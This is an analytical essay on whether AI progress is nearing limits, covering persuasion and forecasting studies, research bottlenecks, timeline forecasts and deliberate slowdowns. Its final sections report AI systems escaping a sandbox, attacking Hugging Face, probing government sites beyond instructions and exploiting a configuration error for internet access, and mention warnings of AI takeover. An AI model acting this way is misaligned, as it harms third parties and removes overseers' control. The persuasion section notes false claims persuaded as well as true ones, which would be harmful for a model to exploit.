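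In chess, people turned out to be far from the limit. The best programs now have ratings more than 500 points above any person's, although people and programs are rated on separate lists. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points below an opponent scores only about 5% of the possible points, mostly from draws. Perfect play would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, but Genewein and colleagues point out that this hardly matters in practice, because programs play superbly with good approximations.

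So an exact limit can be irrelevant, and people can't reliably judge from their own skill how much improvement is still possible. A grandmaster in 1980 could not have worked out from human games alone how much better a machine would play.

### Are people already near the limit?

Kapoor and Narayanan think chess is unusual. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that in many real-world tasks most of the remaining error comes from chance, and that skilled people are already close to the lowest error possible. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

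Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish intelligence from power. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as another such tool, so they compare it both with people working unaided and with people who use AI.

Their argument is useful because its predictions can be proved wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. For each group of human persuaders, the table shows how many points further they moved people than the control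 chat did, and how many points further the AI moved people than those humans did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI's average.

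In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

### The AI's advantage was speed

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

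Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's views moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. The coached debaters made only about 4 or 5, judging by the reported increase, yet were just as persuasive as the slowed AI. Each of their claims may therefore have been more persuasive than the AI's.

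This counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's view that people are near the limit, at least in text conversations. But the debaters were limited largely by how fast they could write, and the AI showed no sign of understanding people better than they did. The AI may also have little room left to improve by making more claims. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 gained about 4 points. Tripling it again would mean a new claim about every eight seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation, which few readers could take in.

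The AI's effect had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

The experiments didn't test Kapoor and Narayanan's exact prediction, because giving away a few pence barely goes against a person's interests. The human persuaders also had no AI help during the conversations and couldn't paste in prepared text. They were strangers to the people they were talking to, and a friend or a doctor might do much better.

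### Parity in forecasting

Forecasting has a clearer limit. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and still has an average error of 0.21, because nobody can know whether the event will happen. Someone who says 60% has an average error of 0.22. Near the limit, a noticeably better forecaster scores only slightly better, and it takes a great many questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

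AI caught up quickly at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* recounts that professional forecasters beat the best AI systems in four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and that their lead was larger at the end than at the start. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still put people ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

That July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, and nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are submitted. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs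 came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI with forecasts that people made in 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) also says the tournament wins are more like exhibition results than a strict head-to-head contest, though its writer works with an AI forecasting company and so has the opposite interest.

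A result from August suggests that forecasters may have little room left to improve on some questions. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters it checked had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. The market may already be close to the best possible forecast, or the forecasters may have answered too few questions for a small advantage to show. One developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, but we hear about him because he won, and an outcome that extreme probably involved a lot of luck.

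Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. *AI is not normal technology* argues that their predictions are already failing, but for forecasting this is premature, because parity with trained people is consistent with what they predicted. A clear and lasting lead over teams of current superforecasters would prove them wrong.

The minimum error also depends on what a forecaster knows, because outcomes look less random to someone with more information. AI can gather a lot of it. For one forecasting question, an AI system read election results in Amharic from PDF files. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says such systems can do a week of its author's research in half an hour, and he doesn't think they are close to their ceiling.

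AI may have more room to improve on questions that are harder to score, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another (for example, how a policy would affect crime). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts think it still trails the best human forecasters.

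### When experiments set the pace

In much of science, thinking takes up only part of the time. If a share s of a project's time goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work and trials. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would last eight years, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. In a field where thinking takes 95% of the time, the maximum speed-up is 20 times. Mathematics is close to this case, since proofs don't require laboratory work.

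An AI might propose new laws of physics very quickly, but somebody has to test them, and experiments on chemical reactions and living things take time. Genewein and colleagues call this an "embodied bottleneck". Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment, but organisms, economies and the weather are too complex to simulate accurately for long.

Narayanan says that AI models have learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing, so they can improve only as fast as people put them to work. He gives the self-driving car as an example.

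The formula makes these limits look stricter than they are because it assumes that better thinking leaves the experiments unchanged, when a good scientist also needs fewer experiments. If AI could rule out enough bad candidates to halve the eight years of laboratory work and trials, the drug would take four years instead of ten, even if no single test ran faster. Companies could also run more tests at the same time if they had the laboratories. Some waits would remain, such as when a trial has to follow patients for five years.

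## When do forecasters expect progress to slow?

Few forecasters say when they expect AI progress to slow. Most instead predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing its own research or matching professionals in every office job. We can still infer something about a slowdown from these dates, because someone who expects such a milestone in 2050 must think either that today's trends will weaken or that those trends measure something less important than they seem to.

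### Slowing from 2027

Toby Ord comes closest to naming a date. He expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his work. He asks where recent gains came from and whether companies can afford to repeat them. Reinforcement learning, for example, is no longer cheap to expand once it takes up much of a company's training compute.

The forum post that predicted METR's trend would slow relied on the same argument. It forecast that the doubling time would return from about 3.5 months to the older 7 months in 2027. By then, two years at the faster rate would have made horizons about ten times as long as the older trend would have, a lead equal to about two years of progress at the older rate. Even after the slowdown, horizons would keep that lead and more than triple every year.

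METR's results for 2026 did not show the slowdown, at least on tasks that a program can check. The doubling time reported in November was still about 3.6 months. Ord's forecast is for 2027, so it remains untested. It also assumes that companies don't find another method that is as cheap to expand as reinforcement learning was in 2024.

### No slowing before AI does its own research

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects progress to speed up until AI has taken over AI research. It became well known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which this happens in 2027.

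For most of 2026, the group forecast a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project added a simple way to calculate the date. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

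months left = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the present speed-up, d is the doubling time in months, and U is the speed-up that corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction, brings the date forward to November 2027. The date moves to spring 2030 if the doubling time is five months and the present speed-up is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value.

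The group made similar forecasts by extrapolating METR's time horizon and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people had chosen the settings for each method, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, gave the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 20% chance of still not having arrived by January 2035.

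METR's study of Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

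They started from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7 (about 2 to the power of 0.8), then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
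| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because they rely mainly on data from Anthropic. The full model had also just failed a test, since in August even its most aggressive version put the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Keeping only the simulations that match the unexpected result makes sense if the model had the right structure but the wrong settings, but Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish what had gone wrong. The February 2027 date is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's records, in which agents failed at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October.

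The evidence conflicts on AI models' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But ten days after the November forecast, METR published its new tests, in which models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless. Newsroom America says the open question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work such as choosing a research direction.

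Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying that their research was speeding up. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI could take control within 6 to 12 months.

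### Panels and surveys

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Part of the gap exists because the later milestone requires a robot to assemble a model car, while the earlier one has no physical test.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

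The largest survey was run by AI Impacts, a research group, which asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a range of plausible outcomes for 2030 instead of a date for a slowdown: progress could slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply as AI speeds up AI research. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, thinks a stall is possible but unlikely. Results published since the report came out in early 2026 make a stall that year look unlikely, but they provide little evidence about 2029.

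### Why the dates are decades apart

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all non-physical work | 2050 |
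| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

Much of the spread comes from what people are asked to forecast. An AI company could replace its researchers while most of the economy still ran on human work, so a forecast of 2027 for the first doesn't strictly contradict a forecast of 2050 for automating the wider economy. Wording matters even within one survey. When AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2116 rather than 2047. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the distant future.

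The condition "before 2100" also makes the 2050 date look earlier than it is. The median expert on the institute's panel gave only an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so it reaches 50% only after 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional. Since August, the group has assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so allowing for any chance of regulation or a pause would make its dates later. The group admits that it was unclear about this before. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some members were already leaving them out.

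Forecasters disagree most about how much AI will speed up AI research. Those who expect a large speedup can predict superhuman agents within a year or two, while those who expect a small one predict slower progress that depends on more chips and ordinary research. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also shift its forecast by years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

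The date of a forecast matters too. The panels in the table answered before METR published its study of Anthropic, and the AI Impacts respondents answered before reasoning models existed.

### Forecasts that came true too early

Forecasters have often underestimated AI benchmark scores. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3% on average, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. The institute now says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect some of the panel's dates to move earlier, although being wrong about mathematics contests doesn't show that the experts are equally wrong about whole occupations.

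People who follow the field closely have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later, and its horizon was estimated at 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described her forecast as much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

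That guess may prove too high. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in September, as second-hand accounts of METR's November update suggest, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the best model to about 85 hours by the end of December. Cotra's January forecast would then have been too low, and the March one slightly too high.

Ryan Greenblatt also expected slower progress than has occurred. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. At that rate it would have reached one working week, or 40 hours, in mid-2027, but it did so in September 2026, most of a year early. He also expected horizons on large, easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive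 easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the ratio at around 20. But it adds that horizons on typical work inside AI companies are shorter than on METR's tasks, so Greenblatt's error doesn't mean he underestimated AI at everything.

### Milestones that came late

In the sixteen months after *AI 2027* was published, AI progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which puts the world two to five months behind it, counting from publication. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China had merged its AI projects and made computing a national priority, and the leading American company had secured itself against cybercrime gangs and its own staff. The group found little sign of either. Its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was more accurate, since its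 latest estimate was seven months.

Naam thinks the scenario is much further off. He calculates that it implies time horizons at 80% success that are 111 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal research tasks and 114 times as long as those on Google's. As with his comparison of METR's chart, part of this gap probably reflects different ways of timing people, and the gap would be smaller at 50% success.

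By November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, this had been one of the measures furthest behind. The change came mainly from METR's study, whose most important evidence is secret, so the scenario can look too early or too late depending on how much one trusts a single estimate.

Eli Lifland's forecasts have swung even more. During 2025, his median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work moved from 2031 to 2035. A year later, he and his co-authors gave such AI about an even chance of arriving before 2028. A date that moves by about seven years in twelve months needs wide error bars in both directions, even if it is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes.

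### Slowdowns that developers choose

Progress can also slow because developers or governments choose to slow it. OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

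In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reports differ on the cause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on American government websites. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* attributes it to a research model that exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

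OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November. Anthropic announced in August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

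These interruptions were too short to affect any public trend. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 11 days of lost progress amount to less than half a point. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same delay shortens the time horizon by about 7%, far less than METR's margin of error. A six-month halt would be visible, since the lost progress would be about equal to the gap between o1 and GPT-5 on the index.

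Calls for a longer slowdown have come from inside the industry as well as from its critics. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR was studying the acceleration at Anthropic at the time, according to ETV Bharat. Sam McCandlish, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, reports that METR thinks the pace there could by default increase further. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that Amodei published a second essay around the start of December, on what AI laws should include. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to make superhuman AI researchers safe. Christiano also wants a pause.

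OpenAI recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because existing researchers moved from other work. Such a shift could slow capability research a little, even without an announced pause.

### A bend without a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months, and the leading companies then agree to tighten limits on training gradually over a year, until the doubling time is eight months. An analyst who didn't know about the agreement could fit a logistic curve to the results. The curve in the earlier example starts at 10% of its ceiling with a four-month doubling time, and its doubling time reaches eight months about a year later, at 55% of the ceiling. The analyst would conclude that AI could improve by a factor of only 1.8 more. The technology would not have this ceiling, and growth could return to its old pace as soon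 as the companies lifted their limits on training.

Records from inside the companies could show whether progress slowed because developers were holding back or because a method had reached its ceiling. In the first case, developers would have chips or finished models sitting unused, and progress would recover quickly after the limits ended. In the second, companies would be spending as much as ever on training and getting less improvement for it. Public scores can't separate these cases, and they miss the capabilities of shelved models.

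Pacing could even distort the best evidence about pretraining. OpenAI has suggested that companies could use the perplexity of their base models to monitor and coordinate the pace of progress. If they agreed to limit how fast perplexity falls, a flat graph would show that they were keeping the agreement, and would no longer be much evidence of whether pretraining still works.

Some slowdowns are partly chosen and partly technical. OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it couldn't make the model behave reliably enough. Halstead suggests that AI's usefulness to programmers may grow more slowly if systems become skilled faster than they become trustworthy. Companies would then have to keep checking work their models could already do, and progress would depend on how quickly researchers could make the models safe to run unsupervised.
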